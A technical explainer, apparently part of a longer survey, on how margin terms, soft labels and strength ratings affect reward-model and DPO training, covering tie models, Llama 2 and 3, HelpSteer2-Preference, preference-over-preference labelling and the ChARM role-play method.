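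Margins can still be useful for reward models despite these results. The usual single pass of training probably stops well before the stage the theorems describe, and Kini and colleagues find that additive terms can help early in training. Data in which the same pair carries opposite labels is also not separable. But the size of a margin's effect should depend on how long training lasts, which varies across published experiments. Li and colleagues trained reward models for two passes through the data, while Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used eight.

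### The margin as a threshold for ties

The margin loss also follows from a much older model of how people compare things. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons that can end in a tie. They reasoned that a judge cannot perceive very small differences and will declare a tie when the perceived difference falls below some threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the model in terms of the reward difference d. With m as the threshold, it is:

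P(A wins) = σ(d − m)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − m)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The margin loss is the negative logarithm of the winner's probability in this model, so a fixed margin implies a rate of ties. If two responses are equal, labellers with a threshold of 1 call a tie 46% of the time, and labellers with a threshold of 3 do so 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to log 3, or about 1.1, so that equal responses tie half the time.

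Most preference data has no ties, either because the labelling form did not allow them or because the developer discarded them. In the full model, wins widen the gap and ties move it back towards zero. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) gives the likelihood, in which each tie counts as one win for A and one win for B.

Suppose 100 people compare two responses, and 30 choose A, 20 choose B and 50 call a tie. Counting each tie as a win for both sides gives 80 wins to 70, and with a margin of 1.1 the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 0.27. If the developer discards the ties but keeps the same margin, the count is 30 to 20 and the gap is 0.78, almost three times as large. The gap grows because the margin is still set for data with many ties, but the developer has removed the ties that would have limited the gap.

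A correct fit to the remaining labels would use the probability that A wins given that somebody wins. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that under Rao and Kupper's model this probability is not a logistic function of the gap. Setting it equal to the observed share p gives:

p / (1 − p) = σ(d − m) / σ(−d − m)

This is the earlier balance equation with m replaced by −m. If labellers have a threshold of 1.1 and the developer has dropped their ties, a margin of −1.1 gives the correct gap for a 60–40 pair, which is again about 0.27.

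In 1970 Davidson proposed an alternative to Rao and Kupper's model, in which the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning. When a comparison produces a winner, the odds of A over B still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so dropping ties loses information but does not distort the reward gap. For tie-free data, the right margin is 0 under Davidson's model and negative under Rao and Kupper's, so neither model justifies a positive margin.

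Developers can also keep the ties without changing the loss by using the 50% target mentioned earlier. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this as counting a tie as half a win for each side. For the 100 people above, this gives 55 wins to 45 and a gap of 0.20 under the ordinary loss.

Chen and colleagues tested how discarding ties affects DPO training. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the gaps on held-out pairs when DPO's penalty strength, β, was 0.1.

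| Training | Clear pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Tied pairs, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The policy trained on clear pairs alone had an average gap near zero on ties only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled out. For most ties, its preference probability was close to 0 or 1. Training on both clear pairs and ties with the Rao-Kupper loss reduced the spread of the gaps to a tenth.

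Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, but adding them with the Rao-Kupper loss did not. The Rao-Kupper policies performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model. So dropping ties barely hurt translation quality here, but it left the policy unable to distinguish close pairs from clear ones. All the ties were constructed as near-ties, so the experiment provides no evidence about diverging pairs.

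The threshold idea extends to labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Afsharrad and colleagues divide the range of possible gaps into intervals, one for each label, and learn the boundaries from the data. The loss for the strongest label is then a margin loss, but every weaker label has a boundary on both sides. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 3, the loss for a pair with that label is lowest at a gap of 2, even if the pair was labeled only once.

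Subtracting a different margin for each rating does not produce a probability model of the ratings. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four ratings, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". At a reward gap of 5, σ(gap − m) is 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 for these margins. These values can't be the probabilities of the four ratings, because they add up to 3.8 and probabilities can't total more than 1. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore object that such margins aren't based on a model of how people choose a rating.

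When the boundaries are learned too, and the model places every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all the rewards and boundaries by the same factor lowers the loss further, so there is again no finite optimum. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large boundaries to prevent it.

### Soft labels and label smoothing

A soft label replaces the verdict "A won" with a target probability q between 0 and 1:

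loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

With a soft label q, the push on the gap d is q − σ(d). It is positive while the gap is too small, zero at log(q/(1 − q)), and negative beyond that. A margin loss on a single label always pushes the gap up. If the target is 75%, the best gap is 1.10. At a gap of 3, the soft label pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.20, while a margin loss with m = 1 pushes it up with a strength of 0.12.

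When several people have labelled a pair, the natural target is the share who preferred A, which gives the same loss as averaging over their individual labels. If a panel is small, such as three labellers, and all of them choose A, the target is 100% and the gap can again grow without limit. Adding one imaginary vote for each response lowers the target to 80% and the best gap to 1.39.

When a pair has only one label, a developer can base the target on the labeller's rating. For example, Afsharrad and colleagues suggest targets of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for four levels of preference strength, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They call these values arbitrary. A poorly chosen target can make a gap too small as well as too large, because a target of 95% pulls a gap that should be 5 back towards 2.94.

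Label smoothing uses the same target for every pair, such as 90% for the response the labeller chose. With that target, the loss on a single label is lowest at a gap of 2.20. On a 60–40 pair, the average target falls from 60% to 58% and the best gap from 0.41 to 0.32. On a 90–10 pair, the best gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Smoothing limits confidence on every pair, even where a large gap is correct, and it doesn't identify the ambiguous pairs.

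Smoothing also does not correct for wrong labels. If labellers choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a 60–40 split in the labels means that about 61% of attentive labellers prefer A. The reward gap should therefore rise slightly, to 0.45, but smoothing lowers it.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared margins, loss weights and rating-based soft labels on three language models and two data sets with graded preferences, scoring each reward model on two benchmarks. Among the three methods, loss weights ranked first in five of the 12 comparisons, margins in four and soft labels in three. Soft labels ranked last in eight. No method was reliably better than the others, and the order changed with the language model and the benchmark.

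Those benchmarks count correct rankings, whereas soft labels are meant to control the size of the gap. In another test, the researchers froze reward models built on Llama and fitted boundaries that turned each gap into a preference rating. On 448 held-out pairs, the soft-label model's predicted ratings were off by 1.7 levels on average, compared with 2.2 for the margin model and 2.7 for the weighted one. With the same data set and language model, soft labels had the lowest ranking accuracy of the three on both benchmarks. A loss can therefore make gaps better predictors of preference strength while making rankings less accurate.

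### What margin theory promises when labels are wrong

Papers on reward-model margins often appeal to classification theory. Chittepu and colleagues cite support-vector machines, which maximise the smallest distance between the training examples and the boundary, and boosting, which tends to increase these distances across the training set. The theory typically bounds a classifier's error on new examples by the share of training examples that fall short of a chosen margin, plus a term that shrinks as that margin grows.

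The margin in these bounds is relative to the size of the model's weights. A linear reward model can meet a requirement for larger gaps by scaling up its weights. Multiplying them all by 3 turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 3 without changing any ranking or improving the bound. Larger gaps on the training data are therefore not evidence of better generalisation unless something holds the scale of the rewards fixed. That scale also matters when the policy trains on the rewards.

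The bounds also apply to error measured against new labels from the same source, including its mistakes. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are flipped. A model that ranks every pair correctly will then disagree with 10% of new labels, and one that ranks 5% of pairs wrongly will disagree with 14%. Low error against noisy labels still indicates a good model here, because the flips don't favour any kind of response. But if labellers consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the bound guarantees only that the model will share their preference.

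Maximising the smallest distance is particularly risky when some labels are wrong. The examples nearest the boundary determine where a support-vector machine puts it, and a mislabelled example that the model has fit is likely to be among them. Practical versions let some examples violate the margin for a penalty. Chittepu and colleagues also cite a 1999 method by Herbrich and Weston that gives each training example its own margin. Herbrich and Weston used error bounds to argue that the method is robust to outliers. This supports varying the margin from pair to pair, but it does not show that a particular formula for m will identify the wrong labels.

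Suppose a tenth of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour B. Training gives a gap of 2.20 without a margin and 3.10 with a margin of 1, whatever the reason for those labels. If they are mistakes and everyone prefers A, 2.20 is too small and the margin improves the gap. If a tenth of people really do prefer B, 2.20 is already correct and the margin makes the model overconfident.

Classification theory mostly deals with which side of the boundary an example falls on. If the margin is the same whichever response is preferred, the majority's choice always keeps the higher reward, so given enough data, the margin would cause no extra errors in a classifier built from the reward gaps. The size of the gap would still be wrong, however. For a 60–40 pair, a margin of 3 would give a gap of 2.32 instead of 0.41.

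## Setting margins from human judgements of strength

To set an adaptive margin, a developer needs to know the preference strength for each pair. The labeller is the obvious person to ask, because they have just read both responses.

### Asking how much better

Most labelling forms ask which of two responses is better and then by how much. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open language models, labellers marked their chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". A labeller who finds two poems equally good and one who can't tell which of two proofs is correct will both tick the last option, so the developer can't distinguish the two cases afterwards.

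In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked labellers one question with seven possible answers: three degrees of preference for each response, and "neither response is valid". They left out "equally good" so that labellers would look harder for small differences. Even so, the average of several labellers' answers rounded to zero, a tie, on 22% of pairs, and the researchers dropped those pairs from training.

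A developer can also ask people to rate each response separately and use the difference between the ratings as the margin. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. This method misses small differences. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and direct comparisons for the same responses, and when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined comparison still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. In their early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences derived from ratings also performed comparatively poorly.

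The developer then needs a rule for turning each labeller's answer into a number. Meta tried two sets of values, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. It didn't base either set on a measurement of how reliably people agree, although reward gaps can be read as log-odds of agreement. If a second labeller would confirm a "significantly better" verdict 80% of the time, the correct reward gap is about 1.4. With a margin of 3, training keeps pushing the two rewards apart strongly long after the gap has passed 1.4.

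### The margin in Llama 2 and its removal in Llama 3

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It tested the margin on the helpfulness model. The table gives the margins Meta tried and the resulting pairwise accuracy for each degree of preference.

| Labeller's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
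|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin helped most on the pairs that the model already ranked best. Tripling it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on those pairs and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the closest ones. *Llama 2* treats this loss as a real effect of the larger margin, but both changes are small. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch for testing, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs. Each overall accuracy therefore has a sampling error of at least 0.8 points either way. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a change of half a point is still weak evidence.

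The margin affected the scores themselves more clearly, pushing them towards the extremes until they formed two separate clusters. The larger margin did this more strongly. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change and recommends work on calibrating rewards. The test compared only reward models, so it does not show whether a policy trained on these scores would gain more from the extra half point of accuracy than it would lose from the distortion.

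As the project went on, the chat models improved and their responses became harder to tell apart. The share of "negligibly better" ratings therefore rose sharply, and the share fell for "significantly better" ratings, where the margin was most useful.

Meta dropped the margin from its next reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but reports no figures. The explanation is plausible, because with enough data the share of labels favouring each of two kinds of response already shows how close they are.

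Labellers for Llama 3 still rated preference strength on four levels, but Meta used the ratings as a filter. It trained both reward models and DPO only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". This may be another reason why a margin added little. Under Llama 2's larger margin values, the remaining pairs would all have had margins of 2 or 3, because the filter had removed the close pairs that need a small margin.

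Lambert, whose book also records the removal, writes that no standard practice for using preference strength has emerged.

### Margins and weights in HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues directly compared the two ways to use a strength rating. They coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3, then either subtracted that number from the reward gap or multiplied the loss by it. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained on the same 6,766 pairs. In half the runs, they first trained the model to predict helpfulness ratings.

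The table gives pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. The overall score averages four categories, three of which appear here. "Chat-Hard" compares good responses with great ones, so its pairs most resemble near-ties.

| First trained on ratings? | Loss | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| No | Margin | 91.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
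| No | Weighted | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Yes | Ordinary | 92.7% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Yes | Margin | 93.0% | 83.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| Yes | Weighted | 93.7% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

Without the first stage, the margin left the overall score unchanged. The safety score rose four points, while reasoning fell three and Chat-Hard fell two. With the first stage, the margin loss did slightly better than the ordinary loss, but the model had already scored 93.0% before training on any comparisons, and the margin loss did not improve on that.

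The weighted loss scored highest both times, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it makes the best use of strength ratings. The result is suggestive, but the weighted loss beat the margin loss by only 1.2 points in one case and 0.7 in the other. A score of about 92% on 2,985 pairs has a sampling error of roughly a point, and the table reports one score per setting. Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, found that neither margins nor weights were reliably better.

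The choice of values may also have limited the margin's benefit. Even a "slightly better" pair got a margin of 1, so no pair was trained with the ordinary loss. Llama 2's margins, by contrast, fell to zero for the closest pairs.

Wang and colleagues also built DPO versions of all three losses, but the differences between the losses disappeared. On Arena-Hard, the policies scored 52.8% with the ordinary loss, 52.6% with the margin and 52.9% with the weight, each with an uncertainty of nearly three points. On AlpacaEval 2 they scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

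Developers sometimes confuse weights with margins because both start from the same ratings. INF-ORM, a public reward model, was trained using a language model's ratings of how much better each preferred response was. The loss for each pair was multiplied by 1, 3 or 10 depending on the rating, so these numbers are weights rather than target margins. Large weights give a few strong opinions a lot of influence. If 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, and the weights are 1 and 10, the loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's is −1.90, which ranks B well ahead. With margins of 0 and 3, the difference in the earlier example was −0.48.

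Graded judgements can also stop the gap between two responses' scores from growing too large. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses labels of good, normal or bad for each response, and trains a model to place the response's score in the matching part of a fixed scale. If the scale runs from 1 to 9 and "good" covers 7 to 9, the scores of two good responses can differ by at most 2 points, however consistently people prefer one of them.

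### Why strength ratings are a weak source

Labellers use rating scales differently. One may reserve "much better" for cases where the other response is false or dangerous, while another may use it whenever there is a clear winner. If each pair has a single labeller, the same pair could get a margin of 1 or 3 depending on who labels it. These errors may be systematic, because developers often assign particular topics to specialists. If code labellers are strict and poetry labellers are generous, the reward model will learn larger gaps for poems.

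Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that people who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers agreed moderately on both the direction and strength of preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. A developer who knows which labeller gave each rating can rank each labeller's ratings separately, so that a margin of 3 means "among this labeller's strongest preferences". This correction works only if the labellers saw similar mixes of pairs.

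Averaging several ratings creates a worse problem when people disagree about which response is better. In the table, negative numbers favour the first response and positive numbers favour the second. The last column shows the result of the rule used by Wang and colleagues. They kept the three most similar labels, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. They also discarded any pair whose rounded average was zero.

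| Labels | Plain average | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | Discarded, average rounds to zero |
| −3, −3, 3, 3 | 0 | Discarded, labels too far apart |
| −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | −0.6 | First response slightly better |
| −3, −3, −3, 3, 3 | −0.6 | First response much better |

A plain average gives the diverging pair in the second row the same strength as the near-tie in the first. It can also give the same strength to a mild, fairly consistent preference and a three-to-two split between strong opposing preferences. The rule sensibly discards the even split, but it turns the three-to-two split into the strongest possible preference because the three labels it keeps all match. That pair gets a margin of 3, although the correct gap for a 60–40 split is 0.41.

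Developers should therefore keep the direction of a preference separate from its strength. They can first count how many labellers chose each response, and use the strength ratings to set the margin only when nearly all of them chose the same one. For the other pairs, they can set the margin to 0 and keep every label, which preserves the split between labellers.

### Comparing one preference with another

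Chittepu and colleagues propose replacing the rating scale with a comparison between preferences. A labeller sees two preference pairs, each with its preferred response marked, and judges which preference is stronger. The labeller doesn't have to decide what counts as "much better", so differences in how people use a scale matter less. The idea resembles MACBETH, a 1994 method from decision analysis that builds a numerical scale from judgements about differences in attractiveness.

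The researchers' instructions for an AI labeller compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, a user asks for a poem about dogs, and the preferred response is about a dog while the other is about a cat. In the second, a user asks which has two hands, a dog or a cat. The preferred response explains that both have four paws, and the other calls the question invalid. The preference is stronger in the first pair because the cat poem is off topic, while both answers about hands are defensible.

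The method, called preference-over-preference labelling, treats this verdict as a statement about reward gaps: the gap on the poem pair should be larger than the gap on the hands pair. The weaker pair's current gap becomes the target margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(stronger pair's gap − fixed copy of weaker pair's gap)

The two pairs can have different prompts because the loss compares only the reward gap within each pair, so it never directly compares responses to different prompts. The method doesn't need a preset margin for each rating. The margin can be any size and changes as the model learns.

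Without the fixed copy, training could lower this loss just as easily by shrinking the weaker gap as by increasing the stronger one. Suppose the poem gap is 1.2 and the hands gap is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.51. Reducing the hands gap to −2 would cut the loss to 0.04, but the model would then prefer the wrong answer about hands. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the margin as a constant during training, so the comparison doesn't push the weaker gap up or down.

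### Keeping the margin under control

A margin taken from the model's own gaps can make those gaps keep growing. Suppose the stronger pair's gap is 8 and the weaker pair's is 7.5. The ordinary loss would barely push on a gap of 8, but with a margin of 7.5 the push is 0.38, more than a thousand times as strong. The stronger pair's gap keeps growing, and it may then serve as the margin for a third pair. Chittepu and colleagues report that unbounded margins made the loss fluctuate and sometimes explode in the DPO version of the method.

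They therefore clip the margin to between 0 and 10. The table shows the effect on the poem pair when its gap is 1.2.

| Gap on the hands pair | Margin after clipping | Loss on the poem pair | Push on the poem pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.86 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 10 | 8.80 | 1.00 |

The lower limit matters when the model ranks the weaker pair wrongly. An unclipped margin of −2 would reduce the push on the poem pair to 0.04, so the model would learn almost nothing from one pair because it ranked another wrongly. The limit sets the margin to zero instead, which gives the ordinary loss.

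The upper limit prevents a runaway loss but is too loose to keep the gaps realistic. A Bradley-Terry gap of 10 means that more than 9,999 people in 10,000 would choose the same response, and people rarely agree that much on pairs that need labelling.

A second copy of the policy, used only to calculate margins, steadies them further. After each update, the copy keeps 99% of its old weights and takes 1% from the current policy, so a noisy training step has little immediate effect on the margins for other pairs. If the policy changed suddenly and then stayed put, the copy would take about 69 updates to cover half the distance. Calculating the margin takes one extra pass through the copy at each step.

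### Which preferences to compare

A set of 60,000 preference pairs allows about 1.8 billion comparisons between pairs. Chittepu and colleagues used 120,000 of these, two per preference pair, and chose them in two ways.

In iterative sampling, every preference takes its turn as the stronger one and meets two weaker preferences. In random sampling, the developer draws two preferences at random and asks which is stronger. Because only the stronger pair gets a push, random sampling trains the model more often on strong preferences. The expected number of times that a preference appears as the stronger one depends on where it ranks in the data set:

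| Strength of the preference | Iterative sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than 10% of the others | 2 | 0.4 |
| Stronger than 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Stronger than 90% | 2 | 3.6 |

Random sampling therefore combines a margin with a weight. The model may never learn from a very weak preference which response is better, much as if the pair had been filtered out. Chittepu and colleagues also relate random sampling to the weighted loss from HelpSteer2-Preference. In their experiments, random sampling produced higher win rates, while iterative sampling produced higher pairwise accuracy on data like the training set. Some of that difference probably comes from how often each kind of pair appears rather than from the margins.

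They also offer a theoretical explanation for it. For a linear reward model, they prove an upper limit on the error rate that includes a term proportional to √(Σ 1/m²), summed over the training examples, where m is each example's margin. One example with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to the sum as a hundred with a margin of 1. Random sampling includes fewer weak preferences, so its limit is tighter. But the limit becomes infinite if any margin is zero, so it can't be used to decide how to treat near-ties, where zero is the right margin.

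Random sampling is also easier to carry out with people. A developer using iterative sampling has to find two weaker partners for every preference without knowing the strengths in advance. If a preference is stronger than only a tenth of the others, finding each partner would take about ten attempts, although the developer could reuse the failed attempts as comparisons for the other pair.

Both kinds of label make data collection more expensive. A strength rating takes one more click from someone who has already read the responses. A comparison of preferences requires the labeller to read two prompts and four responses, in addition to the ordinary labelling. In the published experiments, these comparisons came from language models instead of people. They were either derived from score differences in UltraFeedback, whose scores language models had assigned, or made by GPT-4.1-mini, which judged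 a sample built from 5,000 preferences. The claim that people make these judgements more consistently than they use rating scales therefore rests on studies of other kinds of comparison.

### When people dispute the preferences being compared

Asking a labeller which of two marked preferences is stronger assumes that they agree with both. In the earlier pair, where a user is panicking about a presentation, the data might mark the brisk reply as better. A labeller who much prefers the warm reply then has no good answer. They could call the marked preference weak because they don't share it, or strong because the replies differ a lot.

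The researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to call a preference strong if there is a large discrepancy and the preferred response is clearly better, and weak if the two responses are very similar. A diverging pair fits neither description. The model could answer that it could not decide, and the researchers discarded those answers, but nothing in the instructions suggests that people might disagree about the marked winner.

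Even labellers who accept both verdicts may not provide what the loss needs, because they report how strongly they feel, while a Bradley-Terry gap reflects how many people would make the same choice. Suppose 60% of people strongly prefer the brisk reply and 40% strongly prefer the warm one. On a second pair, 90% mildly prefer the answer without a spelling mistake. Most people would say they feel more strongly about the first pair, so the second pair's gap of 2.20 becomes the first pair's margin. If the developer keeps everyone's labels and applies that margin to all of them, the gap that minimises the loss on the first pair rises from 0.41 to 1.57, which makes the model more confident about the pair that people disagree on more.

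Chittepu and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates labelling errors. In one test, they made errors more likely when two preferences had similar strengths, which simulates a labeller who can't tell which preference is stronger. These errors don't change the winner of any pair, so the test doesn't simulate people who disagree about the winner.

A developer could instead ask labellers which verdict more people would share. This is closer to what the reward gap means, but labellers would have to guess other people's opinions, and repeated labels on the same pair would measure those directly. It is safer to collect repeated labels first, then compare strengths only between pairs whose winners are not in dispute. Each labeller should also choose a response in both pairs before seeing which responses are marked as preferred, and skip the comparison if either choice differs from the marked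 one.

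## Setting margins from a model's own signals

A developer can avoid the cost and inconsistency of strength ratings by calculating the margin from the scores that the model in training already gives both responses. The drawback is that the labels are supposed to correct those scores.

### Confidence and difficulty call for opposite margins

Some methods follow a confidence rule, which sets a large margin when the model's own scores clearly favour the response the labeller preferred. Others follow a difficulty rule, which sets a large margin when the scores are close or favour the other response.

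| Pair | Margin under a confidence rule | Margin under a difficulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, ranked correctly | Large | Small |
| Near-tie | About zero | Large |
| Wrong label, and the model favours the better response | Zero or negative | Large |
| Correct label, but the model favours the worse response | Zero or negative | Large |

A wrong label and a correctly labelled pair that the model misranks look the same in the model's scores. The confidence rule weakens the push towards the label in both cases, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also weakens the correction on misranked pairs, where the model most needs it. The difficulty rule corrects misranked pairs more strongly, but it also pushes the model harder towards wrong labels.

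For near-ties, the confidence rule looks better in the earlier calculations, because a positive margin exaggerates slight preferences. But the scores may be close only because the model has not yet learned a difference that people see clearly, which would be a reason for a larger margin.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models give diverging pairs reward gaps about as large as those for agreed pairs, so neither rule detects the diverging ones. On these pairs, a confidence rule will therefore often set a large margin when the label agrees with the model's ranking and a small or negative one when it doesn't.

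Researchers had tried simpler versions by 2024. An ensemble margin is a confidence rule that uses the average reward gap from several separately trained models. Averaging reduces random error but does not remove mistakes that all the models share. A batch-average margin uses the mean gap of the current training batch, so ambiguous and clear pairs in the batch get the same margin. Recent variants of DPO mostly put more weight on hard pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) strengthens the target margin for these pairs, and *AMaPO* amplifies the gradient on misranked ones.

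### The act-adaptive margin

The best-documented confidence rule comes from role-play, where a chatbot speaks as a fictional or historical character and the quality of a reply is largely a matter of taste. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a reward model starts out as a language model. If the developer keeps the part that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), the network can be used to calculate how likely it would have been to write each response.

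The method has four steps:

1. The language model reads the preferred response and records a loss for each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Adding these up gives the response's language-modelling loss.
2. It does the same for the rejected response.
3. The margin is the rejected response's loss minus the preferred response's loss.
4. The reward model trains on the usual margin loss plus a small fine-tuning term, which keeps the network good at writing in character.

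In symbols:

M = L(rejected) − L(preferred), where L(y) = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

total loss = −log σ(reward gap − M) + α × L

Fang and colleagues set α to 0.01. They hypothesize that a model whose own writing resembles the preferred response understands the character better and can therefore judge the pair better.

In one of their examples, a boy with an exam coming up asks Doraemon, a robot cat from a Japanese comic, for magic bread that helps him memorise things. In the preferred reply, Doraemon grumbles and starts looking for it. In the rejected reply, he refuses and stomps. The table gives invented losses for a four-token piece of each reply.

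| Reply | Token losses | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Rejected | 1.5, 0.8, 1.6, 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.25 |

Summing the losses gives a margin of 2.0. If the reward gap is currently 1, this margin increases the size of the gradient that widens the gap from 0.27 under the ordinary loss to 0.73. Averaging the losses gives a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.38.

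### Why the sum over tokens matters

The choice between sums and averages matters much more for responses of normal length. The table shows margins for longer responses, again with invented losses.

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Margin from sums | Margin from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens, 2.0 each | 40 tokens, 2.0 each | +20 | 0 |
| 40 tokens, 2.0 each | 30 tokens, 2.0 each | −20 | 0 |
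| 40 tokens, 2.0 each | 30 tokens, 2.5 each | −5 | +0.5 |

With sums, the margin depends mostly on length. A margin of +20 makes the push almost 1 at any realistic gap, and a margin of −20 makes it almost zero. The reward model would learn from pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply and learn almost nothing from most of the others. This would be a serious flaw because labellers often disagree about length.

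The formula in *ChARM* sums the loss over tokens, but standard training software averages it by default. The experiments may well have used averages, which would also fit their results better. Anyone who reimplements the method should use averages.

The derivation has a related gap. Fang and colleagues start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses is from the distribution that produced each response. The divergence equals the language-modelling loss minus the entropy of the source distribution, and they drop the entropy because training cannot change it. Dropping it does not affect minimisation, but it changes the size of the margin by an amount that differs from pair to pair. Longer responses usually come from distributions with more entropy, so keeping the entropy terms would have offset some of the effect of length.

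### Whether gradients pass through the margin

The margin depends on the same weights that training adjusts, so training can lower the loss by shrinking the margin instead of widening the reward gap. It would shrink the margin by making the rejected response more likely and the preferred one less likely, whereas an informative margin requires the opposite.

Chittepu and colleagues block the equivalent shortcut in their method with a stop-gradient. *ChARM* does not mention one. Its fine-tuning term, assuming it trains on the preferred response, counteracts the shortcut by lowering that response's loss, but only with a strength of α = 0.01. The margin raises the same response's loss with a strength equal to the push. If both use the same version of the loss, the fine-tuning term is stronger only when the push falls below 0.01, which happens once the reward gap exceeds the margin by 4.6. A stop-gradient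 is therefore safer than relying on the fine-tuning term.

### The margin adds the language model's preference to the reward

Suppose that the developer does block the gradient, and that some labellers prefer A and others B. The fixed margins examined earlier were the same whichever response a label favoured. The act-adaptive margin changes sign with the label. If the language model gives A a log-probability m higher than B's, a label for A gets a margin of m and a label for B gets −m. With d as A's reward minus B's, the two losses are:

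label for A: −log σ(d − m)

label for B: −log σ(−(d − m))

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with d − m in place of d. If a share p of the labels favours A, the loss is lowest at:

d = log(p / (1 − p)) + m

The first term is the correct Bradley-Terry gap, and the second is the language model's own preference.

| Share of labels for A | Best gap, language model favours A by 1 | Best gap, no preference | Best gap, language model favours B by 1 |
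|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 1.41 | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| 90% | 3.20 | 2.20 | 1.20 |

When people are almost evenly split on a pair and the language model has no preference either, the method leaves the reward gap correct, which is the advantage of a confidence rule. When people are evenly split but the language model favors one response, the method makes the model's preference look like the public's. When people are split 60–40, a modest model preference for the less popular response is enough to reverse the ranking.

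The same formula suggests why the method could still raise accuracy. A language model's average log-probability is a second predictor of which response sounds right for a character, and combining two imperfect predictors often beats using one. The gain should be largest when the reward model has been trained on few labels. If this explanation is right, a developer could get a similar benefit by training an ordinary reward model and adding the average log-probability to its score afterwards. *ChARM* does not report that comparison, which would show whether the margin needs to be in the loss.

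### Role-play results

Fang and colleagues trained two reward models from Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One scored replies for knowledge consistency, meaning whether they fit the character's identity and background, and was trained on 4,873 expert-labelled pairs. The other scored attractiveness, which covers emotion, style and interaction, and was trained on 4,600. The table gives each model's agreement with human labels on characters it had seen in training and on new ones.

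| Training method | Consistency, seen | Consistency, unseen | Attractiveness, seen | Attractiveness, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 62.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Margin, no fine-tuning term | 67.4% | 62.6% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Margin and fine-tuning term | 73.8% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 59.2% |
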